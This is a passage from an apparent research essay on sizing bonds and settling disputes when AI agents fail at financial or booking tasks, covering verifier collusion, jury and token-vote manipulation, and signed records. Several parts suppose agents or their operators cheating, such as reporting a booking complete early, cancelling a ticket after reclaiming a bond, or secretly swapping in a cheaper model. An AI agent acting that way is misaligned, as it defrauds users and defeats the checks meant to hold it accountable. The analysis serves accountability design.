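Larger bonds matter when several failures happen together. In a separate test, a bond of ten times the cap covered eight simultaneous failures in full but fell 2,983 units short with 16, as expected for a bond that can pay at most ten full claims. An operator that runs the same model for many customers should expect one bad update to cause many claims at once.

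When claims were inflated and no challenger disputed them, losses rose about fivefold, from a normal level of 3,782 units to 18,853. The paper doesn't separate real damage from the inflated part of the claims, so the increase may overstate the actual harm. Even so, it shows that the automatic route depends heavily on someone having enough to gain from checking claims. When challengers responded, they defeated every inflated claim, but when some of them colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims.

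Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested the routing rule by introducing ten types of fault, and it sent every claim where they expected. Because they wrote both the rule and the expected answers, the test shows that the software follows the design, but not that the design treats real claims correctly.

The only tests on working software used a Postgres database, a code repository and an imitation of an Amazon cloud service, all on the researchers' machine. The system rejected 19 of 60 test cases because the action went outside its permitted scope. In the admitted cases, recovery left 43% to 52% of the harm in place. Every receipt came from software under the operator's control and was therefore level L2, so none of these cases would have qualified for automatic settlement under Recourse's rule. The main simulation assumed L1 receipts, which would require database companies and other providers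 to sign records of what agents did.

### Irreversible payments

Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, which make up much of a transaction agent's work. In task A, a failed trade reverts, but a trade completed on the wrong terms doesn't. The unauthorized leveraged bet in Lichtenberg's example would therefore fall outside Recourse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also treats completed financial settlements as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues put transfers in the same class as emails, but treat refundable purchases as reversible at a cost. A flight booking could belong in either class, depending on fare rules that the agent may have misread.

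Excluding every transfer seems stricter than necessary. Recourse excludes actions because nobody can credibly undo the harm or measure it in advance. A mistaken payment usually can't be undone, but the direct loss can be measured in advance. If an agent wrongly sends someone $600, nobody may be able to get it back, but the direct loss is $600. Anyone can verify the payment if it was on a blockchain. A bond could repay that amount without a recovery step. The harder problem is fraud, because a principal could trick the agent into paying an accomplice and then collect the same amount from the bond.

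Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, do cover payments, by penalizing operators whose agents break rules. An operator might promise that its agent will pay only approved merchants, or never spend more than a set amount at once. A user who suspects a violation can ask a verifier to check the record of the agent's actions. If the verifier confirms the violation, the user receives a fixed sum from the operator's deposit, whether or not the agent completed its task. The researchers accept that users may trick agents into violations, but argue that an agent should follow its rules anyway.

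This approach can cover harm outside the task. In task B, a rule against cancelling existing bookings without permission would cover the principal's hotel booking. In tests on three sets of recorded agent runs, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. However, the approach pays nothing if the agent follows every rule but never books the flight.

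An operator could post both kinds of money, but some harm would still be covered by neither. The $560 ticket for the wrong date might come from an approved airline and cost less than the spending limit. The purchase would then break no rule unless the operator had registered one for that particular booking. The principal would receive the $250 bond for non-delivery and bear the other $560.

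## How large must a bond be?

The $250 bond in task B equals the cost to the user of a late replacement ticket. That is the right amount if the bond is meant to compensate the user. But a bond can also be meant to deter an operator from defaulting on purpose or to give it a reason to take care, and each purpose requires a different amount.

A bond meant to compensate the user should equal the user's loss. The operator's costs don't matter, but the user is compensated only if the failure is recognized. If half of all failures are mistaken for successes, users whose transactions fail recover an average of only $125 from a $250 bond.

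For deterrence, the operator's gain matters instead of the user's loss. An operator that is considering a deliberate default compares what it would save with what it expects to forfeit:

detection rate × bond ≥ gain from defaulting

This is the central idea of Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. In the earlier example where the fare in task B rises to $640, the operator saves $40 by defaulting, so the bond must be at least $44.44 at a detection rate of 0.90 and $80 at 0.50. These figures are the operator's total loss when the task is ruled a failure, so if the user also withholds a $15 fee, the bond can be $15 smaller.

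The user, however, rarely knows the operator's gain, which changes with every fare update. A busy platform could raise the bond after each failure, as with the adaptive penalty for Ethereum's builders. Alternatively, the bond could be based on the user's loss. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets the best fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula it traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. For a $250 loss and a detection rate of 0.90, the bond would be $278. An operator that defaults then expects to pay for the full loss, as efficient-breach theory recommends, and nobody needs to know the operator's costs to set the bond.

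### A bond that makes care worthwhile

Accidental failures call for a different calculation. Suppose a check costs $2 and raises the probability of a correct booking from 80% to 98%. Whether a bond makes the check worthwhile depends on both kinds of mistake in judging the result. The detection rate is the probability that a real failure counts as a failure, and the false-slash rate is the probability that a successful delivery does. If an agent succeeds with probability s, its operator expects to forfeit:

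bond × [(1 − s) × detection rate + s × false-slash rate]

A check that raises s makes the first kind of forfeit rarer and the second kind more common. It pays for itself if:

bond × (detection rate − false-slash rate) × rise in success probability ≥ cost of care

With a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-slash rate of 0.05, the bond must be at least 2 / (0.85 × 0.18), or about $13. With rates of 0.50 and 0.20, the minimum rises to about $37.

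The false-slash rate weakens the bond's incentive because an operator that delivers can still forfeit the bond. At the better pair of rates, a successful delivery lowers that risk from 90% to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell make the same correction for fines and credit it to Png (1986). The correction also applies to deliberate defaults, so deterring the $40 default takes a bond of $47 rather than $44.

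The table compares the bonds for task B at both pairs of rates. It also shows what a careful operator, whose agent succeeds 98% of the time, expects to forfeit per booking.

| Aim | Bond at 0.90 and 0.05 | Expected forfeit | Bond at 0.50 and 0.20 | Expected forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the $2 check worthwhile | $13 | $0.88 | $37 | $7.63 |
| Deter a default that saves $40 | $47 | $3.15 | $133 | $27.47 |
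| Compensate a $250 loss | $250 | $16.75 | $250 | $51.50 |
| Make a defaulting operator face the full $250 loss | $294 | $19.71 | $833 | $171.67 |

The bond for care is the smallest because this check is cheap and very effective. If the agent already succeeded 95% of the time and the same $2 check raised that to 98%, the bond would have to be $78 at the better rates. As agents become more reliable, each further check prevents fewer failures, so the bond must be larger to make the check worth running.

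If the false-slash rate is as high as the detection rate, no bond is large enough, because delivering doesn't improve the operator's chances of keeping its money. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) shows how quickly the required stake grows near that point for a statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of honest sensor readings as manipulated. When the test catches 29.4% of manipulations, the minimum stake is 4.1 times the cheater's gain. The stake rises to 11.5 times the gain when the test catches 13.7%, and to 36.8 times when it catches 7.7%. In the last case, dividing the gain by the detection rate alone would give a stake of only 13 times the gain.

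The detection rate also depends on the kind of failure and the level of checking. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of rules for markets of AI agents, gives manipulated timing a detection probability of about zero under one level of checking, 0.67 under another and at least 0.90 under a third. When three verifiers decide by majority vote, the detection probability falls to zero if two of them collude, so a bond sized for honest verifiers would have no deterrent effect.

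### What mistakes do to prices and participation

At the worse pair of rates, a careful operator expects to forfeit $7.63 per booking, nearly four times the cost of the care the bond is supposed to encourage. About 95% of that expected loss comes from bookings that went well. Even at the better rates, successful bookings account for 73% of the expected loss, because the agent succeeds so often that wrongly slashing 5% of successes takes more money than correctly slashing 90% of failures.

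Operators have to recover this cost from users. Suppose an operator charges $15 per booking and spends $6 on everything except the $2 check. At the better rates, it earns about $6.12 per booking with the $13 bond. At the worse rates, it loses 63 cents per booking with the $37 bond, so it must raise its fee or leave the market.

A careless operator saves the $2 but expects to forfeit $2 more, so at the minimum bond its profit is the same as a careful operator's. The mistakes therefore raise costs for both, and the operators with the thinnest margins, who are not necessarily the worst ones, leave first. Polinsky and Shavell note that raising a fine to make up for errors discourages people from taking part in the activity at all. Png proposed subsidizing participation to correct this. In a market for agents, users would have to fund that subsidy through higher fees.

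In the table's third row, a bond that fully compensates a $250 loss costs a careful operator $16.75 per booking even at the better rates, more than its entire fee. Keeping the cost of false slashing below $1 would require a false-slash rate of about 0.4%. Compensation therefore requires much more accurate judgments than encouraging care does.

One response is to have the bond pay only part of the compensation. In the standard that Hua and colleagues propose, the operator forfeits its collateral up to the user's loss, and an underwriter pays the rest. In task B, a $47 bond could deter the $40 default while insurance covered the other $203. The operator would lose less from a false finding, but the underwriter would also pay some false claims and include their cost in its premium. The arrangement saves money mainly if the underwriter investigates claims more carefully.

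Hua and colleagues also simulated how collateral affects participation. They assumed that the share of operators willing to post it falls steadily from 90% when the amount is negligible to 10% when it equals the full sum at risk. User losses fell by between 16% and 44%, depending on the collateral rule, and fell most under a moderate rule. The simulation shows that a very large bond can leave users with less protection, but it can't establish the best size for a real market because the willingness figures are assumptions.

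### Checking fewer tasks

A low detection rate does less harm when it comes from checking few tasks than from judging them badly. Suppose an accurate review costs $3 per booking and achieves the better pair of rates. Reviewing every booking would cost more than the care it encourages. A platform could instead review one booking in ten at random and require a bond ten times as large, about $131. Both rates would fall to a tenth, so the operator would have the same incentive and still expect to forfeit only $0.88 per booking. The average review cost would fall from $3 to $0.30 per booking.

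Becker used this reasoning to explain why a government might prefer rare but severe punishments. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for people indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines the largest fine they can pay with correspondingly few checks. They also explain that this can go too far, because some offenders can't pay and the chance of a large fine harms people who dislike risk, including those who obey the law but fear a mistaken conviction. A small operator may find a rare $131 loss harder to absorb than frequent $13 ones. Random checks also compensate users poorly, because a user whose failed booking isn't checked receives nothing.

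### The cost of locked capital

Money in escrow can't earn a return elsewhere, so the operator's capital cost is:

bond × annual yield × days locked / 365

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, estimate that low-risk investments on blockchains yield 0.013% to 0.020% a day, or roughly 5% to 7% a year. At 5%, the capital cost of a fully backed bond in each of the three tasks would be:

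| Task | Bond | Time locked | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selling 10 ETH | $30,000 | 1 minute | 0.3 cents |
| B: booking a flight | $250 | 4 days | 14 cents |
| B, with ten more days for disputes | $250 | 14 days | 48 cents |
| C: supplier contract | $50,000 | 1 year | $2,500 |

For short tasks, locking up the bond costs much less than false slashing. Even an operator that has to borrow at 20% a year would pay only $1.92 to lock $250 for two weeks. But the operator still has to raise the full amount, and a service that makes 10,000 bookings a day on those terms would need $35 million in escrow, which favors large companies.

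For long tasks, the capital cost can exceed the fee. If the operator in task C charged $2,000, its $50,000 bond would make honest work unprofitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) calls this "over-staking" and suggests that it could make honest work less attractive than cheating, which would defeat the bond's purpose. The paper's analysis assumes that the capital cost stays below the fee, so it leaves over-staking for later work.

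Requiring smaller bonds from operators with good reputations would save capital. A well-regarded agent has more future business to lose, but users also trust it with more money it could take. Gatta and colleagues find that, in their model, a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat when the share of users' money an agent could take at once is large compared with its future fees. In their baseline example, an agent can take 70% of the money it handles, earns a 6% fee, and pays a small cost to start again under a new identity. If locking up the bond costs 5% of its value per period, their formula requires a bond of about 62% of the money handled to remove the immediate gain from cheating. This figure excludes the cost of doing good work and the value of future business. A discount for reputation is therefore safer if the bond still grows with the amount at risk.

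### One bond behind many promises

An operator with 100 open bookings needs $25,000 to back a $250 bond on each. It might prefer to keep $5,000 in a common pool, reasoning that more than 20 bookings are unlikely to fail at once. Whether that is safe depends on how closely the failures are related.

*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2026) studies the same question for restaking, in which money that already secures a blockchain also backs promises to other services. In its simplest example, one unit of capital backs three commitments. If the owner divides the unit among them, three failures produce claims of one unit in total. If the whole unit backs each commitment, the same failures produce claims of three units.

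Their formula for the spread of total claims, when each failure costs a full bond, is:

variance = p(1 − p) × G² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

Here p is the probability of a claim on each task, G is the sum of the promised bonds, and ρ is the correlation between claims. H measures how concentrated the promises are and equals 1/100 for 100 equal bookings.

If 5% of the bookings lead to a claim, claims total $1,250 on average. If claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $545, and the $5,000 pool will almost never run out. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about $2,485, and the pool is only one and a half standard deviations above the average. Taking on more bookings wouldn't solve this, because it would shrink the risk from independent failures relative to the total but not the risk from common causes.

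Zhang and colleagues list shared software, cloud providers and operators among the common causes. AI agents have another, because many operators build on the same few models. If an update makes a model misread dates on an airline's website, agents from competing operators may all book the wrong day. An insurer that covered several of these operators would face all their claims at once. Each user could also lose more than $250, because they would all be looking for replacement seats at the same time. Simultaneous failures also exhausted the bond in one test of Recourse.

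Operators may want to share collateral anyway, because they earn the extra income while users bear much of the risk. In a simulation with strong common causes of failure, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing more reuse of collateral multiplied rewards by 2.47 and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. The data are synthetic, and the losses are measured as claims before the available money is divided.

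A pool also stops deterring once it is empty. After 20 successful claims, the operator has nothing left in it to lose on the other 80 bookings. Shang and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem among companies that run AI models for customers. A provider posts a stake and loses a fraction of what remains each time an audit catches it secretly substituting a cheaper model. Each penalty is smaller than the last while the savings from cheating stay the same, so a stake that just satisfies Becker's rule at the start becomes too small.

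The extra stake this requires depends on how long the provider expects to stay. With a 1% chance of an audit, a 20% slash and a daily discount factor of 0.95, the stake must be about 4% larger than Becker's rule suggests. But a factor of 0.95 seems too low. Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day. Together with operators' capital costs, this implies a factor of about 0.985 to 0.995, at which their formula requires 13% to 39% more stake than Becker's rule. Taking the whole stake after one detected failure removes the need for extra stake, but an honest provider can then lose everything it staked because of a single mistaken finding. Making the provider restore its stake before accepting more work would avoid both problems.

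Some designs tie a participant's penalty to other participants' failures. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) proposes such a rule for participants hired to produce mathematical proofs, and concedes that they may be less willing to post collateral if they can lose it even after submitting their own proof. Operators of AI agents would similarly object to paying for a rival's failure, even if both used the same model.

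For short tasks, full backing is probably worth its price. With two-week locks and a 5% yield, replacing $25,000 of separate bonds with a $5,000 pool saves the operator only about 38 cents per booking, and the pooled guarantee might fail when many users need it at once. In task C, where one bond can stay locked for a year or more, pooling saves much more and is harder to rule out.

### Who should receive the forfeited money?

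A bond of a given size gives the operator the same incentive whether the forfeited money goes to the user, goes to an insurer or disappears, although the choice matters to everyone else. This assumes that none of the money returns to the operator, as some does through CoW's pool.

Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that forfeited bonds should go to the user. It responds to a discussion of ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents on Ethereum, in which the proposed designs would burn those bonds. Moonbeam has an interest in the answer because it is building guarantees for work done by AI agents, though it says it hasn't yet deployed its escrow and guarantee contracts.

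Moonbeam gives three reasons for paying the bond to the buyer instead of burning it. Burning punishes the provider but leaves the buyer uncompensated. Buyers who know they will be repaid can hire a provider for its guarantee without knowing its reputation, which helps newcomers. And if the payment can't exceed the damage that an adjudicator finds, nobody profits from being harmed.

The first two reasons are persuasive, and the earlier figures add another. At the worse pair of rates, the bond for care adds $7.63 to the cost of each booking. If users receive the forfeited money, they get that amount back on average, although mostly for bookings that succeeded. If the money is burned, users pay the higher price and get nothing back. Becker similarly observes that fines cost society almost nothing because someone else receives what the offender pays.

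The third reason depends on accurate findings of failure. If a user who received the right ticket has a 5% chance of winning a false claim for $250, filing it gains them $12.50 on average. Users can also provoke failures. Someone who no longer wants to travel might add a condition that no flight meets, or delay answering the agent's question until the deadline has passed. Burning the money instead of paying it to users removes the incentive to do these things, but leaves users with valid claims uncompensated.

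A cap on the payment also weakens deterrence if it limits what the operator forfeits. If half of deliberate failures are detected, an operator that pays only the $250 damage when caught expects to pay $125 per deliberate failure. It is better to set the amount the operator loses separately from the amount the user receives. The operator might forfeit $500, of which $250 goes to the user and the rest pays for reviews or is burned. The user could also bear the first $25 of any loss, like the excess on an insurance policy, which would give them some reason to write clear instructions. A fee for filing a claim, refunded if the claim succeeds, would discourage false claims.

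### Sizing a bond for task C

None of the formulas gives a usable bond size for the $50,000 supplier contract, because nobody knows the loss or the gain beforehand. A better negotiator might have got the same goods for $46,000, making the loss $4,000. If the supplier fails to deliver and a factory has to close, the loss could exceed the value of the contract.

The operator's gain is equally uncertain. The operator may have saved $20 of computing by ending the search early, or the supplier may have secretly paid it $3,000. Suppose an arbitrator who reviews the negotiation recognizes a bad result 30% of the time and mistakes a good one for a bad one 15% of the time. A bond of about $133 would then be enough to deter the operator from ending the search early, but deterring it from taking the secret payment would require $20,000.

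Basing the bond on the user's loss doesn't help much. To make the operator face the full $4,000, the bond would have to be $26,667. Locking that up for 18 months at 5% would cost $2,000. An operator that negotiated well would still have a 15% chance of forfeiting it, for an expected loss of $4,000. The bond would therefore cost an honest operator $6,000, more than the harm it was meant to prevent. According to Hua and colleagues, users who can't cap their possible losses are likely to delegate only low-stakes tasks.

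The parties could instead attach the bond to steps that they can check. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for harm with penalties for dangerous acts. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill, a regulator can fine the owner $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank. The $1 million fine is easier for the owner to pay, and the regulator can impose it without waiting for a spill.

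In task C, the agreement might require written quotes from three suppliers. If obtaining the extra quotes costs the operator $200, and a review has a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-slash rate of 0.05, a bond of $235 is enough. The operator could get it back within weeks. Other parts of the contract, such as a maximum price or a signing deadline, could have their own small bonds.

But an agent can collect three quotes from suppliers it already knows to be expensive. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same weakness in regulation. An inspector can easily see whether a factory has installed smoke-cleaning equipment, but not whether anyone maintains it, so the firm has too little reason to keep it working. A $235 bond can ensure that the agent gathers the quotes, but not that it negotiates well.

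## How is failure established when the outcome is disputed or partly hidden?

The detection and false-slash rates determine a bond's size, and both depend on who judges the result and what they can see. The table lists six methods, ordered roughly from least to most judgement required, and shows what each could settle in the three tasks.

| Method | Task A: selling 10 ETH | Task B: booking a flight | Task C: supplier contract |
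|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain check | Whether $30,000 arrived in time | Nothing, unless the airline issues tickets on a blockchain | Only payments made in tokens |
| Record signed by a third party | Not needed | Route, date, stops and price | The agreed terms and, later, delivery dates |
| Optimistic settlement | Not needed | Claims that neither side disputes | Clear steps, such as obtaining three quotes |
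| Paid jury | Whether the agent misread the instruction | Unclear fare conditions | Whether the agent ignored a better quote |
| Vote of a governing body | Whether a better price was available | Too slow and costly for one ticket | Too slow and costly for one contract |
| AI evaluator | Whether the agent misread the instruction | Whether the booking meets the five conditions | Signs of careless negotiation |

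### Blockchain checks and signed records

CoW Protocol combines several of these methods. CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules* groups the rules by who enforces them. The smart contract blocks any trade below the user's limit price. CoW's own software, which runs outside the blockchain, checks technical rules such as each token having a single price within a batch of trades. Token holders can punish other violations, including unfair prices, after the trade.

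In task A, the smart contract checks the $30,000 as part of the trade. The check costs only gas, and the solver cannot fake the amount. But if the agent had promised the best available price, the contract could check only what arrived, not what another route would have paid. Relying on prices from outside the blockchain adds another weakness. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on traders who manipulate bets on token prices by moving the market just before settlement. An operator could try the same with a bond that uses a market price to measure the user's loss.

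The best evidence for task B would be a booking record digitally signed by the airline. It would show the route, date, stops and price, and the agent couldn't alter it. Software can check a signature almost instantly and at almost no cost, but companies first have to provide such records. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention DECO and Town Crier, systems that can prove what a website sent even if its owner signs nothing.

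A signed record shows only what was true when it was signed. An agent could buy a refundable ticket, present the record, recover its bond and then cancel the ticket. A user could also cancel the ticket and claim that the agent never bought it. A second record from after the deadline, showing who cancelled, would expose either deception. But signed records can't clarify vague terms from the airline. If "refundable" turns out to mean vouchers, a signed confirmation that says only "refundable" won't show that. Similarly, a bank's record shows that $560 left the card, but not whether it bought the right ticket.

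In task C, a signed contract proves the price and delivery dates, and a carrier's record can later prove that the goods were late. Neither shows whether a careful agent would have chosen another supplier.

### Optimistic settlement

Under optimistic settlement, most claims need no judge because nobody disputes them. The largest record of such settlements comes from Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and UMA, the blockchain system it uses to rule on outcomes. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it, according to Polymarket. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, UMA's token holders vote.

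*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) traced 159,447 proposals up to November 30, 2025 and found 1,604 disputes, or 1%. When nobody objected, the median delay after the deadline was under ten minutes. After a second dispute, settlement took a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version of Polymarket's software.

The low dispute rate doesn't prove that 99% of proposals were correct. But Polymarket traders have money on both sides of every question, so a wrong proposal hurts people who are probably watching. A flight booking has only one user, and an error may go undisputed if that user is asleep during the two-hour dispute window.

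Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 rulings that UMA voters made on disputed proposals before June 2026. In 54% of them, the voters found that it was too early to decide. UMA responded by designing a version of its oracle in which only approved parties may propose outcomes but anyone may still dispute them, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Agents could also report too early, for example by calling a booking complete while the airline is only holding the seat. A bond could set a smaller penalty for a premature report than for a failed task, since the agent may still deliver.

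### When a challenge pays

Optimistic settlement works only if someone has a reason to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate when an outsider would dispute a claim. Suppose the person making the claim posts a bond b, a challenger must post γb to dispute it, and inspecting the evidence costs c. A challenger who believes the claim is false with probability p gains b if right and loses γb if wrong:

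expected gain = p × b − (1 − p) × γb − c

The challenge pays if this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than:

(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

With bonds of $100 on both sides and an inspection cost of $10, the challenger must be more than 55% sure that the claim is false to expect a profit. With bonds of $10, the threshold is 100%, and a challenger who is certain only breaks even, so nobody has a reason to check. Many tasks for AI agents are small enough to have this problem.

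A smaller dispute bond makes challenges easier. If the claim bond is $100, cutting the dispute bond from $100 to $50 lowers how sure a challenger must be from 55% to 40%. But a challenger could then profit while being wrong more often than right, and each mistaken dispute would delay an honest operator's money. The formula also applies only if the winner receives the loser's whole bond. If half of it goes to the judges and both bonds are $100, a challenger has to be 73% sure.

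Before inspecting a claim, an outsider usually knows only how often similar claims are false. If inspection reveals the truth, the outsider will dispute only false claims and can win b each time. Inspection is then profitable on average when the share of false claims is above c/b. This second threshold follows from similar assumptions but doesn't appear in the paper. The table compares the two thresholds for equal bonds.

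| Claim bond | Inspection cost | Required belief that the claim is false | Share of false claims at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 100% | 100% |
| $100 | $10 | 55% | 10% |
| $750 | $10 | 51% | 1.3% |
| $10 | $0.20 | 51% | 2% |

The last row uses Liu and colleagues' estimate for an AI-assisted check. They estimate that a human check costs $1 to $4, based on 5 to 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour. Cheap AI checks could therefore make small claims worth inspecting, if the AI gets the answer right.

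The last column also shows a limit on how honest outside checks alone can make a market. With a $100 bond and $10 inspections, outsiders lose money by checking when fewer than one claim in ten is false. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't pay anyone to watch, so small or unusual claims remain exposed.

The user has a stronger reason to check than an outsider does. In task B, the user can read the ticket and receives $250 if the challenge succeeds. With $10 bonds and a $10 inspection cost, the user breaks even if the challenge has about a 7% chance of succeeding, while an outsider would need 100%. The bigger problem is that the user may not notice the failure in time, so the deadline for disputes needs to be much longer than Polymarket's two hours.

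False claims by users create the opposite problem. Suppose a user has the right ticket but demands the $250 anyway. If the operator disputes 90% of such claims and always wins, a claim bond of about $28 makes the attempt unprofitable. If it disputes only half, the bond has to be $250, and many users with valid claims wouldn't risk that much.

Collusion can undermine the process even when someone objects. An operator could report a success that never happened and have a friend dispute it with weak evidence, so that the operator wins and closes the case before the user responds. The user therefore needs a right to submit evidence in any dispute about their task.

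### Paid juries

Kleros is a blockchain arbitration service that pays strangers to decide disputes. It draws jurors at random from people who have locked up its tokens, with better odds for those who lock up more. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fee and receive tokens from those who voted against it. The losing party can appeal to a new jury with twice as many jurors plus one.

A jury can judge matters that signatures can't prove. In task B, it could decide whether vouchers count as free cancellation. In task A, it could decide whether a leveraged bet was a reasonable interpretation of the user's instruction. But jurors see only the evidence that the parties submit, and they can't force an airline to open its records.

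Liu and colleagues price 20 minutes of checking at $4 per juror, so a jury of three costs $12. An appeal to seven jurors adds $28, and a further appeal to fifteen adds $60. Actual fees would have to be higher because jurors also pay blockchain fees and risk losing tokens. Each stage has its own deadline, so a case with appeals can take weeks.

Kleros makes the losing side pay the winner's fees, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. This discourages frivolous disputes but can also discourage small valid claims. Suppose the agent in task B forgot a $40 checked bag. With one $12 jury, the claim is worth bringing if the user has at least a 23% chance of winning. If the operator is sure to appeal once, the loser will owe $40 in fees, so the user needs at least a 50% chance.

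Jurors earn money by matching the majority, which encourages honesty as long as each expects the others to find the true answer. If the evidence is long and the fee is small, a juror may do better by skimming it and guessing how the others will vote. A party could also bribe jurors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, supports secret ballots, panels with relevant expertise, and larger juries on appeal, which make a verdict more expensive to buy.

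Task C would need jurors who understand purchasing. Three specialists who each spend five hours on the case at $80 an hour would cost $1,200. They could notice if the agent had ignored a cheaper quote in its inbox, but they couldn't know what price a supplier would have accepted from a tougher negotiator. Recourse is designed to send such disputes to Kleros, but its public test used a stand-in for the jury, so the test doesn't show how well jurors would judge them.

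### Votes by token holders

Anyone who stakes UMA's tokens can take part in its final vote, and larger stakes carry more weight. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes a Polymarket spokeswoman as saying that only 0.2% of markets reach a vote. Some of those markets involve large sums.

In March 2025, UMA ruled on a market with about $7 million in trading, which asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, UMA accepted "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. *SoK* suggests that one way a vote can go wrong like this is that voters who expect a large holder to win may vote with that holder rather than for the truth.

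Other disputes were about wording. A market with more than $200 million in trading asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA ruled that it wasn't (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). In December 2025, voters had to decide whether admitting a small group of testers meant that Polymarket had gone "live" in the United States (Bloomberg, 2025, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*). In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market disputed whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

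A near-unanimous vote doesn't necessarily end the argument. In one market, traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Liu and colleagues note that it sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale after it. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power used supported "No" and that many traders objected.

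Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their security analysis because punishing voters for missing the correct answer makes little sense when there may not be one. Task C has this problem if the agreement promises "the best available terms". A condition such as "a reasonable layover" would cause the same problem in task B, but the user can replace it with "under three hours".

The wording can also change late. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by the creators of Polymarket's questions, and most came after the request for a ruling but before anyone proposed an outcome. A user who could clarify booking instructions while the agent was working could turn a success into a failure. The bond should therefore depend on the instructions the agent accepted, unless both sides agree to change them.

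### Voters with a stake in the result

Token voting is easier to manipulate when a few people hold most of the votes. *SoK* reported in 2025 that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes, and that the top 13 held more than the 65% needed to decide an outcome. According to The Defiant, a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. The investigation also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

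Barron's (2026) found more conflicts of interest in a random sample of 50 votes. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market, and they always voted in line with their bets. The two investigations covered different disputes and may have identified voters' accounts differently. A matching vote doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who believes in an outcome may both bet on it and vote for it. But a voter who stands to gain more from a bet than they risk by voting has a reason to ignore the evidence.

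Liu and colleagues found that in 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, an attacker could have gained more from a false ruling than the value of the stake needed to control the vote. UMA also has no independent way to punish a dishonest majority, because the majority's answer counts as correct. Liu and colleagues propose a second panel that could review a vote and slash those who supported a false result. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit filed in 2026 also alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

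Nobody would buy control of UMA to save one $250 bond, but an operator with 10,000 bookings a day would benefit from many rulings at once and might already hold the tokens needed to vote. Agent bonds would therefore need a rule against parties voting on their own cases, which is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous.

### CoW's fair-price rule

CoW's token holders judge the more technical question of whether a solver followed the protocol's fair-price rule. The rule, called EBBO (Ethereum's Best Bid and Offer), requires solvers to give users at least the price available from major public trading pools. It covers the part of task A that the smart contract can't check, which is whether the user could have gotten a better price elsewhere.

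*CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) sets out how to prove a violation. The accuser chooses a moment between the start of the auction and the trade, and shows a route through approved pools that would have paid the user more. The solver owes the difference but has 72 hours to propose a different moment. CoW's core team may then calculate a new amount, which is final.

Suppose the user in task A had set a limit of $29,700 and received $29,800. If the pools were offering $29,860 when the auction started, the solver owes $60. If the solver instead points to a later moment when the pools offered only $29,820, it owes $20.

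An earlier draft compared the trade with every block in the period and used the result most favourable to the solver. One participant objected that this would take too much work, and that prices at the start of a block can differ from those a solver could get later in the block. The final version leaves it to the solver to find a more favourable comparison, because the solver knows which prices it used. A bond for task B could work similarly. The user would have to show that a suitable fare existed while the agent was searching, and the operator could respond with evidence that the fare had already sold out. But airlines, unlike blockchains, don't keep a public history of prices, so someone would have to save the fares at the time.

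CoW DAO's *EBBO violations* gives users three months to report a violation, and the solver then has 72 hours to repay them. If it doesn't, CoW bars it from auctions and publishes the calculation. After another 72 hours, token holders vote on whether to take the refund from the solver's bond and pay the user. If they reject the proposal, the solver may return. With a week-long vote, the process takes about two weeks from the notice to the solver. Unlike CoW's automatic penalties, the process compensates the person who lost money.

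### The Barter and GlueX cases

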